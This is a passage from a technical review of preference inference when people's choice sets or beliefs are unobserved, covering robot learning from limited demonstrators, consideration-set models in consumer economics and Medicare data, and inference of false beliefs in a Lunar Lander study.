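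They also considered waiting for users to show the full range of what they can do. This would take too long, because people teaching a task rarely demonstrate their worst options. Suppose a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 5 and values scaled from 0 to 1. Even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that they have turned the cup over at least once is at most 29 percent.

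### What the theorem guarantees

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating a person's choice set is "risk-seeking" and underestimating it is "risk-averse". They measure risk by comparing entropies, as in the gridworld experiment. Compared with an ideal learner that knows the true choice set, a risk-seeking learner is overconfident and a risk-averse one is overcautious.

The proof assumes that the person always chooses the best trajectory in their true choice set and that the learner expects them to, which corresponds to an infinitely large β. It also requires the assumed set to contain the demonstrated trajectory, which is easy to arrange because the robot has just seen it. Finally, no two trajectories can have the same value under any candidate reward function.

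Under these assumptions, the likelihood of a demonstration is 1 if the demonstrated trajectory is the best in the assumed set according to the candidate reward function, and 0 if another trajectory in the set is better. Each candidate therefore either keeps its prior probability (before rescaling) or is ruled out. Adding trajectories to the assumed set can rule out more candidates but can't restore any, so a learner that overestimates what the person can demonstrate is left with the same candidates as the ideal learner or fewer. A learner that underestimates the person is left with the same candidates or more.

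Inferring less entropy from fewer candidates also requires a prior that is uniform or close to it. If a learner gives one candidate a probability of 90 percent and two others 5 percent each, eliminating the first makes the learner less certain, because the remaining two are equally likely.

The two errors differ more in their worst cases. If the assumed set includes a trajectory that the person would have preferred but couldn't produce, the learner eliminates the true reward function. It may then become certain of a wrong one, or it may eliminate every candidate, which would at least reveal that something was wrong. If the learner underestimates the person as much as possible, the assumed set contains only the demonstration, so the learner eliminates no candidates and its belief doesn't change.

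Jonnavittula and Losey don't state this, but the same reasoning implies that if a learner only underestimates what a person can show, it never eliminates the true reward function and never assigns it a probability below the prior. This is because the best trajectory in the true choice set is also the best in any subset that contains that trajectory.

This guarantee fails if people make mistakes. Suppose a skilled user, who could produce all five coffee trajectories, wants to empty the cup but spills only 75 percent. With β = 1, a learner that correctly assumes the full set assigns a probability of 88 percent to the user wanting to spill. If it instead assumes that the user could only have spilled 75 or 100 percent, it assigns a probability of 73 percent to the user wanting the cup upright. Assuming a small set keeps the robot from inferring that a clumsy user meant to spill, but it can also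 make the robot attribute a deliberate spill to clumsiness.

Learning nothing can also cause problems. The theorem is about what the learner believes, but a robot that has learned nothing about the coffee still has to choose how to hold the cup. Its remaining uncertainty is most useful if the robot can act on it, for example by asking the user.

### Tests with simulated users and students

Jonnavittula and Losey then dropped the assumption of perfect choice and simulated people with different values of β in four environments. In one, the person steers toward a goal while avoiding lava but can see only a small area around them. In two others, the person balances a pole on a cart or lands a spacecraft but can't change their input as often as they would like. In the last, the person guides three race cars through an obstacle course but can control only one at a time.

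The researchers compared their method with a learner that knew the true choice set, a standard Bayesian learner that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and a learner that used only noisy deformations. They wrote a short list of possible reward functions for each environment and measured how much probability each learner gave to the true one. Their method did well at recovering what the simulated people wanted. The standard learner was overconfident, and the two that used smaller sets were overcautious, as the theorem predicts.

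The user study had 10 participants, all students at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 22. They used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint robot arm. In one task, they had to drop trash into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around the obstacle, but the students could control only the position of its hand. In another, they had to stack a marker carefully while the researchers added random noise to the arm's movements. In the third, the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

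Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot learned from them by the standard method, by noisy deformations alone, and by the full method with all three kinds of alternative. The researchers measured error, the distance between the inferred and true reward weights, and regret, the true value of the best trajectory minus that of the trajectory the robot learned. Both were lower with the full method than with the other two. Jonnavittula and Losey present these results as bar charts and give no averages, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely. On seven-point survey scales, the students also rated the full method higher on measures including how well it had learned their goal, how much they would trust it and whether they would use it again (p < 0.01).

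Noisy deformations alone didn't reveal what the students wanted, which suggests that the simpler alternatives are an important part of the method. But the study involved few people, and the researchers created the students' limitations. These were therefore the same for everyone and stayed constant, whereas the limitations of a person with a disability may change from day to day.

The three tasks also test somewhat different things. The students who couldn't rotate the arm are the clearest case of a restricted choice set. Those who stacked the marker could aim correctly and still miss because of the added noise, so a lower β could also account for their failures. A user who doesn't realize that moving the arm tilts the cup has a false belief about the controls, which is a separate source of error.

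### When a large set is better and when a small one is

Freedman and colleagues advise designers to make the assumed choice set large. Jonnavittula and Losey advise the opposite. They cite Freedman and colleagues' experiment as related work but don't discuss the advice that came with it.

The two recommendations are based on different measures. Freedman and colleagues looked mainly at average regret over randomly drawn choice sets, which is a poor guide to results for users whose best options are always missing. Jonnavittula and Losey's theorem compares confidence and worst-case beliefs without accounting for how often the worst case occurs. A large set could therefore do better on average in one population and still fail badly for the people who most need an assistive robot.

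The most important factor is whether the person could have done the best thing. The table uses the coffee example again, with β = 1 and one demonstration. Both users want the cup upright, and the percentages show how sure the learner becomes that they do. The small set contains the demonstrated trajectory and the one that spills 25 percentage points more.

| User | Demonstration | Large set (all five trajectories) | Small set |
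|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | spills nothing | 98% | 73% |
| Limited | spills 75% | 12% | 73% |

For the skilled user, the large set is correct, and using the small one discards useful evidence, because the user really did reject the trajectories that spill most of the coffee. For the limited user, the large set adds three trajectories that they would have preferred but couldn't produce. The robot would treat these as rejected and count them as evidence against the user's true preferences.

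An extra option can thus be harmless, or even helpful, if the person values it less than what they chose, but it is dangerous if they would have liked it better. In the gridworld classification, the large set is a reasonable choice when the likely error is A2, where the best option was available to the person. When the best option was unavailable, as is normal for the limited coffee user, the error is B2.

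Freedman and colleagues' advice therefore suits skilled people who can do more or less what they want, such as an experienced operator with good controls. Jonnavittula and Losey's advice suits people whose abilities or equipment limit what they can do. It also suits the peanut shopper, even though their difficulty was with attention rather than skill.

A small enough set, like a large enough one, would rule out B3 errors, the most damaging class in the gridworlds, because it includes nothing that the person couldn't have done. Jonnavittula and Losey's generated sets could still lead to B3 errors, because they always omit some real options and may include a deformation that the person couldn't have produced.

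The papers also disagree about confidence. In the gridworlds, assuming too many options usually made the learner underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey found that it causes overconfidence in theory and in simulation. The value of β explains why the gridworld results conflict with their theorem. With an infinite β, an extra option can only eliminate candidates, but with a finite one it can also make the learner less sure, as in the peanut example. β doesn't fully explain the conflict with their simulations, because they also varied it there. The two experiments used different tasks and candidate reward functions, and neither paper tests which difference matters.

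### Later work on limited demonstrators

Later researchers have tried to learn from limited demonstrators without deciding exactly what each person could have shown. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, compare each person with the best of all possible behavior but allow them to fall short of it. Someone declares a limit for each demonstrator on how far short they may fall. The learner then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their own limit.

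In the coffee example, the limited user falls 3 points short of the best trajectory if they want the cup upright, but only 1 point short if they want to spill. If the robot allows for a shortfall of up to 3 points, it keeps both possibilities. If it sets the limit at 1, it rules out the true one, that the user wants the cup upright. A more skilled demonstrator, who spills 25 percent and has a limit of 1, falls 1 point short if they want the cup upright and 3 points short if they want to spill. With this demonstrator added, only the wish for an upright cup remains possible.

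Kim and colleagues prove that such a combination can recover the right reward functions even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrations cover enough different behavior. The proof requires that the declared limits never exclude the reward functions the learner is meant to find. Expecting too much of a person can therefore rule out the right reward functions, and expecting too little leaves more candidates, much as in Jonnavittula and Losey's theorem. The designer needs only a single number per person instead of an unknown set, but still has to know roughly how limited each person is.

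A robot that only has to reach a goal can learn without estimating what a person is able to show it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies competent people who do as well as a restrictive interface allows, such as a joystick that moves an arm along one axis at a time. The learner ignores which actions the person took and rewards progress toward the goal. It estimates progress from the demonstrations and extends these estimates to places that only the robot has visited. On a real robot arm, a policy that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object, and the new method took 12 seconds.

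In one of their gridworlds, the person could move only horizontally and vertically, and the robot found a diagonal shortcut. A learner with too large a choice set would have interpreted the person's longer route as a rejection of that shortcut. Li and colleagues avoid this mistake by assuming that the person wants to reach the goal efficiently. They acknowledge that the method doesn't apply to tasks without a clear goal state. It would also help little with the coffee task, since rewarding progress would get the cup across the table sooner without teaching the robot to hold it upright.

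In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) train a robot to learn from imperfect teachers by imitating them directly, without inferring a reward function. They surround each demonstrated action with a set of nearby actions that the teacher may have meant, and the robot looks for a simple, consistent policy that stays within these sets. Enlarging these sets gives the teacher more benefit of the doubt, which is the opposite of what enlarging an assumed choice set does.

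If the set is too small, the robot copies the teacher's mistakes, and if it is too large, the robot misses details of what they meant and can do worse than if it had copied the demonstrations. A robot arm trained this way on demonstrations from 20 students played air hockey better than arms trained with three other imitation methods. But the method works best when errors vary around the right action. If every demonstration tilts the cup in the same direction, the simplest policy consistent with them also tilts it.

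People who struggle to demonstrate a task may be able to describe what they want. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis, the kind of user the 2020 study was meant to help but didn't include. The participants watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and commented freely in speech or writing. A language model turned their comments into rules for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it notifies the user.

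This took the participants about six minutes on average. Comparing settings in pairs makes the choice set known, because the options are explicit, but a full set of comparisons would have required 153 choices. The participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and found this much more tiring. Occupational therapists judged that the resulting rules were safe and reflected the users' preferences. The rules cover only three settings that the researchers chose in advance, so the study doesn't show that comments could replace demonstrations for a task like carrying coffee.

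None of these methods estimates the choice set itself. In principle, a learner could infer it along with the reward function. Suppose the coffee robot starts by considering it equally likely that a user can produce all five trajectories or only the two worst. After one demonstration that spills nothing, it assigns a 98 percent probability to the user wanting the cup upright, the same as when it assumes the large set. After one demonstration that spills 75 percent, the probability is 60 percent, and after three of these it is 92 percent. The robot does well with both users, but only because the true choice set is one of the two it considers. A real user's choice set could be any of a vast number, and demonstrations alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

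## What consumer data show about unobserved choice sets

Economists and marketing researchers have long faced the same problem with purchases. Sales records show what a person bought, and often what else was available, but not which products they looked at. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a buyer compares. If a shopper could have bought anything in the store, the consideration set is their true choice set.

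In 1977 the economist Charles Manski put unobserved choice sets into a general model of choice. In this approach, the probability of a purchase is an average over all the sets the buyer may have considered:

P(j) = Σ π(C) · P(j | C), where the sum runs over every set C that contains product j.

Here π(C) is the probability that the buyer considers exactly the products in C, and P(j | C) is the probability that they then choose j. Researchers often model P(j | C) with the logit formula, economists' name for Boltzmann choice. π(C) is harder to model, because ten products can form 1,023 consideration sets. A model that Joffre Swait and Moshe Ben-Akiva used in 1987 gives each product its own independent chance of being noticed, so ten products need only ten probabilities.

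Many studies avoid the problem by assuming, often without saying so, that everyone chose from all the available options or from some known subset of them. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the most common approach.

### How buyers come to look indifferent to price

A shop sells two kettles that differ only in price: one costs $20 and the other $22. Each dollar lowers a kettle's value to the buyer by 1, so with β = 1, 88 percent of the people who see both kettles buy the cheaper one. But the cheaper kettle is on the bottom shelf, where 40 percent of buyers never look, and these people all buy the expensive one. The cheaper kettle's share of sales is 0.6 × 0.88, or 53 percent.

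A researcher who assumes that everyone saw both kettles looks for the price weight w that would produce this share:

1 / (1 + e^(−2w)) = 0.53, which gives w = 0.06.

The true weight is 1, so buyers who care a good deal about price seem to barely care about it. If half of them overlooked the bottom shelf, the estimate would be −0.12, which would imply that they prefer to pay more. This is the same error as in the peanut shopper example, but across a whole market.

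Researchers usually have data from many different prices, and they can give each product a constant that stands for everything about it except the price. This helps only in part, because some of the error moves from the price weight to the product constants. Suppose that on some days both kettles cost the same, and 30 percent of buyers take the one on the bottom shelf. The model that fits both these days and the days when the prices differ has a price weight of 0.48, and its constant for the bottom-shelf kettle is 0.85 points lower than for the other kettle, even though the two are identical.

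Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, measured the distortion in a laboratory, where they controlled what people saw. They gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices from random subsets of ten products sold at the university bookstore, at random prices. Each student then received the product they had picked in one of the 50 choices and kept the money left after paying for it.

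When the researchers used the products each student had actually seen, the estimated weight on price was −0.173 per dollar, which means a $5 price increase cuts the odds of choosing a product by 58 percent. When they assumed that every student had chosen from all ten products, the estimate was −0.054, which means the same increase cuts the odds by 24 percent. The assumption also made products that rarely appeared on the screen look unpopular. The estimated value of the first product relative to the tenth was 0.37 when they used the products students had seen and −1.41 when they assumed all ten.

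The experiment's design determined the direction of the price error. Expensive products were more likely to appear, as they might be in a shop that puts its most profitable goods at eye level. If cheap products had appeared more often, the students would have seemed to care about price more than they did.

### When the bias runs the other way

In the kettle shop, suppose instead that 40 percent of buyers overlook the expensive kettle. The cheaper one then gets 93 percent of sales, and the estimated price weight is 1.28. This estimate makes the buyers who overlooked the expensive kettle look more careful with money than they are, because they never considered paying more.

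Limited budgets can have this effect on a large scale. Pesendorfer, Schiraldi and Silva-Junior (2023), in *Omitted budget constraint bias in discrete-choice demand models*, give an example in which half the population has an income of 4 and the other half an income of 10. A product costs 5, so only the richer half can afford it, and 80 percent of them buy it. A researcher who assumes that everybody could have bought it sees that only 40 percent of the population did, and attributes too much of the non-buying to dislike of the price. The researcher estimates a price sensitivity of 6.8, when the true value is 4.

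They then compared models with and without a budget limit on car sales data from three countries. Leaving out the limit raised the estimated price sensitivity by an average of 11 to 78 percent, depending on the country and model version. They used annual income as the limit and consider this conservative, because households spend only a small part of their income on transport. But people also buy cars on credit, so a household may be able to buy a car that costs more than its annual income.

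A model can overestimate how much people dislike high prices and still underestimate how much sales fall when prices rise. In a second example, incomes are spread evenly between 1 and 10, and the researcher estimates a price sensitivity of 5.9 instead of 4. The model then predicts that a 1 percent price increase will reduce sales by 1.33 percent, when the true figure is 1.74 percent. The prediction is too low because the model doesn't account for people who can no longer afford the product at the higher price.

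### When the options depend on the buyer

A store shelf shows every shopper the same products, but a hotel website may show each traveler the hotels it predicts they will like, so the options people see depend on their preferences. If a learner ignores this dependence, its estimates are affected by choice set confounding.

Suppose half of all travelers love beaches and would choose a beach hotel over a city hotel 80 percent of the time, while the other half would choose it 20 percent of the time. If everyone saw both hotels, each would get half of the bookings. But a booking website shows the pair to 90 percent of the beach lovers and only 10 percent of the others, so 74 percent of the people who see it book the beach hotel. A learner that treats these people as typical travelers will overestimate the beach hotel's popularity.

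This can happen even if the learner has a record of exactly what each traveler saw. Its likelihood may be right, but its prior is wrong for these travelers, because being shown the beach hotel is already evidence that a traveler likes beaches.

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations, offers two corrections. Inverse probability weighting weights each choice by one over the probability that someone with the traveler's characteristics would have seen those options. Each beach lover's booking counts 1/0.9 times and each other traveler's booking counts 1/0.1 times, which brings the beach hotel's share back to 50 percent. Regression includes the travelers' characteristics in the model of their values, so it recovers each group's share, 80 and 20 percent, separately.

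Both corrections require data on whatever made the website show different people different hotels. If the website used a browsing history that the learner doesn't have, neither correction will fully work. Weighting also requires every kind of traveler to have some chance of seeing each set of options, so it can't be used to predict what beach lovers would do with a list that the website never shows them. When the traveler's characteristics are missing from the data, the list still gives some information about the traveler, which can improve predictions.

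Confounding can also make people's choices look inconsistent when they aren't. If the website adds a surf lodge to the list mainly for beach lovers, people will choose the beach hotel over the city hotel more often when the lodge is listed, as if the lodge had changed their preferences. If this effect disappears once the learner corrects for who saw which list, confounding is a likely explanation. In data on hotel bookings and commuting, such corrections make people's choices look more consistent with stable values.

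A similar connection between people and their options can reverse the sign of an estimate. In the working paper *The Choice Set Matters*, Campbell (2026) simulated the sales of 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets, using preferences he had estimated from a standard dataset. Richer people in the simulation were less sensitive to price. He then added specialty stores selling premium versions of the cereals, but only in the richer markets. A researcher who doesn't know about these stores would record their customers as having bought nothing. The coefficient for income's effect on price sensitivity was +13.96 in the simulation, but this researcher would estimate −2.36 and conclude that richer people are more sensitive to price.

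A choice from outside the assumed set would normally reveal the error. Campbell's researcher never sees one, because every purchase made elsewhere counts as "bought nothing", which is one of the assumed options. Surveys that offer a "no purchase" answer have the same weakness. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* explains that respondents may choose this answer because they have in mind a real product that isn't in the survey, and that ignoring such products can noticeably bias estimates of what people gain from a good.

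### How price changes can reveal attention

Researchers have usually separated attention from preference by finding something that affects only one of them. Advertising, for example, might make people notice a product without making them like it more, but Abaluck and Adams-Prassl doubt that this is its only effect. Other researchers have used surveys or eye tracking. One problem with surveys is that people tend to consider products they already expect to like.

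Abaluck and Adams-Prassl instead use differences in how people respond to price changes. Suppose an insurance plan renews automatically unless the customer picks the only rival plan. Customers who compare the two care about the difference in price, so a $100 increase in their own plan's price affects them the same way as a $100 cut in the rival's. Customers who aren't looking at other plans won't notice the cut, but a higher bill may prompt them to look.

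Suppose 20 percent of customers compare plans and half of them switch, which is 10 percent of all customers. If the rival cuts its price by $100, 60 percent of those who compare switch, or 12 percent of all customers. If the current plan instead becomes $100 more expensive, 60 percent of those who compare again switch, but 25 percent of customers now compare, so 15 percent of all customers switch. A researcher who sees only the 12 and 15 percent can divide 15 by 12 and conclude that a quarter more customers compare plans when their own plan's price rises than when the rival's price falls.

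For very small price changes, the same reasoning gives

∂s₁/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁ = s₁ · ∂(log μ)/∂p₀,

where s₀ and s₁ are the shares of customers who choose the current plan and the rival, p₀ and p₁ are the prices, and μ is the proportion who compare plans. If everyone always compared, the left side would be zero. Anything else on the left shows how attention changes with the price of the current plan.

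This shows the growth in attention but not its level. The figures in the example would be the same if the proportion comparing plans had risen from 40 to 50 percent and fewer of them had switched. To find the level, a researcher can assume that everyone would compare plans if their own became expensive enough, and work back from there, but real prices rarely go that high. Assuming a particular curve relating attention to price requires much less variation in prices, and Abaluck and Adams-Prassl do this in their applications.

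The researchers tested an extended method, in which each product has its own chance of being noticed, on the bookstore experiment. Without using the record of what students had seen, they estimated the weight on price at −0.157 or −0.196, depending on the statistical procedure. Both estimates are close to the −0.173 they got from the true selections, but the missing information made the margins of error about seven times as large. The test also favored the method in one respect, because the researchers had generated the selections with the same kind of model that the method assumes.

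### Attention and preference in Medicare drug plans

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl then applied the method to Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program for older people. Their data covered 79,286 people in 2008 and 2009, who had an average of about 12 plans to choose from. Almost 94 percent kept the plan they already had. People's decisions to switch were nearly three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of other plans, which suggests that many of them weren't comparing plans.

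A standard model assumes that everyone compares all the plans, so it can explain this loyalty only by a strong dislike of switching. It estimated the cost of getting used to a new plan at $1,224. People in the sample paid an average of $1,254 a year in premiums and other drug costs, so the model implies that many would turn down nearly free coverage to avoid changing plans. The model with limited attention estimated the cost at $287. It also estimated that only 15 percent of people looked beyond their current plan in a given year, and that those who did considered about seven.

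People seemed to like plans with unpredictable costs in the standard model but to dislike them in the new one, which is more plausible for people buying insurance. However, the estimated weight on out-of-pocket costs, which people pay themselves when they buy drugs, became harder to believe. It fell almost to zero, although a dollar spent at the pharmacy costs as much as a dollar of premium. In the new model, these costs influence which plans people notice but barely affect how they compare those plans.

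These results require that the unmeasured reasons for noticing a plan are unrelated to the unmeasured reasons for liking it. This would be false if, for example, people hear about plans from friends with similar illnesses. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) relaxes this requirement a little by letting different types of people consider different options, but within each type, what a person considers must still be independent of their tastes.

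### When the two cannot be separated

The method wouldn't detect the problem in the kettle shop. Buyers there overlook the bottom shelf whatever the prices are, so their responses to the two prices are symmetric, as they would be if everyone saw both kettles.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that if people's consideration sets don't change with prices or income, there is always another model in which everyone considers everything and makes exactly the same choices. That model gives each product a person overlooked a lower value than any product they considered, so a buyer who never saw a cheaper kettle makes the same choices as one who saw it and strongly disliked it.

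One kind of price variation could distinguish them. If the shop paid people more and more to take the bottom-shelf kettle and no more than 60 percent ever took it, the other 40 percent probably hadn't seen it. This assumes that anyone who saw the kettle would take it for enough money, and that the payments don't draw attention to the shelf.

Asymmetric responses don't prove inattention either. Bhattacharya and Martin give an example in which everyone considers all the products, but money left over after the purchase is worth more to buyers of one product than to buyers of another. If it is worth 50 percent more, one of the two price responses is 50 percent larger than the other. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge that asymmetries can have other causes, but they point out that limited attention produces a particular pattern of them, which researchers can test for when there are enough products.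 The bookstore data fit this pattern but not a model with full attention and a different price weight for each product.

Barseghyan and colleagues take a more cautious approach and assume only that each person considered some minimum number of options. For example, if there are five options and everyone considers at least three, the option a person picks must be among their three favorites. The method usually gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. If people might have considered only one option, it can't narrow down their preferences at all.

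Barseghyan and colleagues applied their model to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. Earlier studies of such choices had sometimes found implausibly high risk aversion. The model could explain the data with low risk aversion if households had not considered every deductible. For more than three in four households, it could explain the choice only with a limited choice set. The model assumes that people always pick the best option they consider, so one that allowed for mistakes might need fewer limited choice sets.

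Researchers can answer some questions without separating attention from preference. Bhattacharya and Martin show that if consideration sets stay the same, researchers can use how purchases respond to prices and income to calculate how much money would compensate people for a price change. But a robot deciding whether to buy someone the kettle they overlooked has to know whether they would like it.

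### Judging what is good for the buyer

The Medicare estimates lead to opposite predictions about a policy that Benjamin Handel and Jonathan Kolstad proposed in 2015. Under a "smart default", the program would automatically move people to a cheaper plan and let them switch back. The standard model predicts that everyone would switch back, so the policy would have no effect. The model with limited attention predicts that 96 percent of those moved would stay. If the program moved only people whose savings exceeded the $287 cost of adjusting, those people would gain an average of $479.

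Abaluck and Adams-Prassl could not infer these gains directly from people's choices, because the estimated preferences gave premiums far more weight than other costs. They had to choose their own criteria for a good plan, and used its total cost, protection against risk and quality rating.

Freedman and colleagues could measure regret in their gridworlds because they wrote the true reward function themselves, but nobody has a record of what the Medicare customers valued. The consumer studies show that, in ordinary data, changing the assumed choice set can change an estimate more than fourfold or reverse its sign, but they can't show how far either estimate is from the truth. Even a trial of the smart default might not resolve this, because people who stayed in their new plan might be happy with it or might never have looked at another.

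## People who misunderstand the controls: scrambled buttons and a lunar lander game

A person can consider every option and still choose the wrong one because they are mistaken about what it does. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and a woman wants to get to place X. She believes the right-hand button leads to X and the left-hand one to Y, but the buttons are wired the other way round. She presses the right-hand button and ends up at Y.

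The place she wants is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. The learner starts out considering it equally likely that she wants X or Y, and assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. If it knows what she believes, it calculates the probability that she would press the right button as follows:

- if she wants X, e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73
- if she wants Y, e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.27

Its belief that she wants X therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73. If it assumes that she knows how the machine works, the two probabilities swap, and its belief falls to 0.27.

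The hotel guest with the swapped pipes was in the same position. A learner needs to know what such people believe about the plumbing or wiring, but they rarely say. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed a way to infer these beliefs from people's actions.

### Fitting beliefs to known goals

The usual way to learn dynamics is to record many actions and the states that followed them. That would show how the machine works, but the learner needs to know how the woman thinks it works. The states she expected to reach don't appear in any record.

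Reddy and colleagues therefore begin with tasks whose reward functions they already know, such as steering to a marked square. The learner looks for the dynamics under which the person's actions on these tasks would have made the most sense. It calculates the value of each action with the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], where the sum runs over every possible next state s′, and

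V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), where the sum runs over every action a.

Here, T is the believed dynamics. An ordinary Bellman equation sets V(s) to the value of the best action. The soft version also gives some weight to the other actions, so a state with two actions worth 1 and 0 has a value of 1.31. The soft version suits a person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula at every step.

Each task has its own Q, because the goals differ, but all the tasks share a single T. The learner adjusts them together to minimize

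−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) · Σ δ(s, a)².

The first sum runs over the actions the person took, and π is the Boltzmann probability of each one, so this term is small when the model predicts those actions well. The second sum runs over all states and actions. δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and ρ determines how much this difference counts. Without the second term, the learner could pick any Q that predicted the actions and would learn nothing about T.

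This helps with the two-button machine. Suppose someone first asks the woman to go to X, and she presses the right button. A learner that started with no information about whether she knew the wiring now assigns a 73 percent probability to her having the buttons the wrong way round. If she later presses the right button for a purpose of her own, the learner assigns a 61 percent probability to her wanting X. After three presses on the practice task instead of one, that probability would be 71 percent, nearly as high as if the learner had been given her beliefs from the start.

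The method assumes that people act nearly optimally according to their own beliefs, and that these beliefs stay the same. But the woman's belief would probably change as soon as she arrived at Y and noticed her mistake. Reddy and colleagues consider the assumption of stable beliefs reasonable for people who have had some practice with a system, such as a remote-controlled robot, but still find it hard to control. They also assume that the real dynamics are known or that the learner can work them out separately.

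Once the learner has an estimate of what a person believes, it can use that estimate in place of the real dynamics in an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program. An assistant can also use the estimate to help the person directly, by picking the action whose real results are most similar to the results the person expects. When the woman presses the right button, the assistant works out that she expects to reach X and presses the left button for her. It doesn't need to know her reward function, only that she is trying to reach X now.

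### Why one task is not enough

If the learner has data from only one task, it can explain the person's actions by attributing absurd beliefs to them. For example, if someone steering toward the top right corner of a grid presses "up", the learner could infer that they think "up" will take them straight to the corner from wherever they are.

Reddy and colleagues describe an even simpler case, a model in which the person believes that every button leads straight to the target. Such a person would have no reason to prefer one button to another, so the model would predict random presses and fit purposeful behavior badly. A model in which the person believes that only the buttons they pressed lead to the target is equally wrong but fits much better.

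More tasks make such explanations harder to sustain. If the person presses "up" in the same square when the target is in the top left corner, "up" can't lead straight to both corners. The learner has to find beliefs that explain what the person does for every target.

The second remedy is what Reddy and colleagues call an action-intent prior. It is a prior over the person's beliefs, not over their reward functions, and it limits the believed results of an action to things that some action really could bring about:

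T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, a_int) · f(a_int | s, a), where the sum runs over every action a_int.

Here a is the action the person took, a_int is the action they would have taken if they had known the real dynamics, and f is the probability of each a_int given a. The learner now has to estimate only which button the person meant to press, instead of where they think each button leads. On a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, this reduces the table of beliefs from 9,604 entries to 784. It also rules out the belief that "up" leads straight to a distant corner, because no button does that.

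The restriction would be a mistake if someone believed something impossible, for example that a button moves them two squares at a time. It helps most when a person has mixed up real actions, as the woman did with her two buttons.

### Scrambled buttons on a grid

In the simplest experiment, a simulated person has up to 100 steps to reach a target square on a 7-by-7 grid without leaving the grid. There are 49 tasks, one for each possible target square, and the learner gets 1,000 demonstrations of each training task.

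The simulated person is wrong about what the four buttons do. In one version, the confusion is the same everywhere, so "left" might always move them down. In the other, it varies by location, so "left" might move them down in the top half of the grid and right in the bottom half. The person plans almost perfectly given these false beliefs and never corrects them, however often their plans fail.

The learner's estimate of the person's beliefs improved as it saw more tasks. It also did much better when the confusion was the same in every square. This is to be expected, because there are only 24 ways to assign four buttons to four directions, and a learner that works out the assignment in one square knows it for every square. The action-intent prior helped in this case, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied between squares.

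Reddy and colleagues then tested whether these estimates led to the right reward functions. They used the version in which the confusion is the same everywhere, and compared two learners that differed only in what they assumed about the person's beliefs. Each learner inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, and they measured how much true reward the optimal policy for that function would collect.

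The standard learner, which assumed that the person knew what the buttons did, failed to recover the reward function, while the learner that used the estimated beliefs recovered it. This is good evidence that false beliefs can make the inference fail and that correcting for them can fix it. But apart from the confusion about the buttons, the simulated person chose actions exactly as both learners assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction works when the behavior model has other faults.

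Another simulation used a mistake that real people made in a classic psychology study, where their judgments about thrown objects tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. The simulated person steers a moving point with four arrow keys and believes that it moves only while they hold a key down. But each key press changes the point's speed and the point keeps drifting, so the person overshoots the target and swings back and forth around it. The learner inferred from demonstrations of 49 tasks that the person thought there was no inertia. When an assistant translated the person's key presses, the point moved almost straight to the target.

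### Twelve people and a lunar lander

The researchers knew what the simulated people believed because they had written those beliefs into the program. To find out whether real people have false beliefs of this kind, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people, with an average age of 24, to play Lunar Lander. In this computer game, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game is hard because the craft moves fast and tips over easily.

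After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each participant played 45 rounds without help and 45 with an assistant. The order varied between participants so practice wouldn't favor one condition. Each of the nine possible landing sites counted as a separate task with a known goal.

The game's physics depend on seven settings, such as engine power and game speed. The researchers drew 100 random combinations of these settings, and the learner estimated how well each combination explained what people did. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings. The participants' actions fit a slower version of the game better than the one they were playing. They seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed into the ground.

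The assistant used this slower version as its model of what participants believed. When a participant fired a thruster, the assistant predicted the result in the slower game and chose the action that would come closest to producing it in the real game. For each participant, it used a model trained on the unassisted rounds of everyone who had played before them. The researchers later trained a separate model on each participant's own rounds to check that the two models matched.

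With the assistant, participants landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also felt more in control. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the craft carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and their agreement that they had landed between the flags rose from 1.92 to 4.00. They took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30 percent.

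These results show that the assistant helped people land, but not that the learner could have inferred what the participants wanted, because the researchers knew the goal of every round and never had the learner infer it. Only the simulated grid experiment tested whether better estimates of people's beliefs lead to better estimates of their rewards.

The study is also weaker evidence about beliefs than it might seem. Reddy and colleagues had no record of the players' true beliefs, so they cite the assistant's success as support for their estimates. But a craft that moves 30 percent more slowly is easier to land whatever the player believes about it. A player who understands the physics perfectly but reacts too slowly will also fire the thrusters late, so their actions will also fit a slower game. An assistant that simply slowed the craft down might have helped as much, but the study did not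 include one for comparison.

Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with, and so plan with a simpler version. This would make little difference for inferring rewards, because the learner needs the dynamics a person plans with, whether or not the person believes they are accurate.

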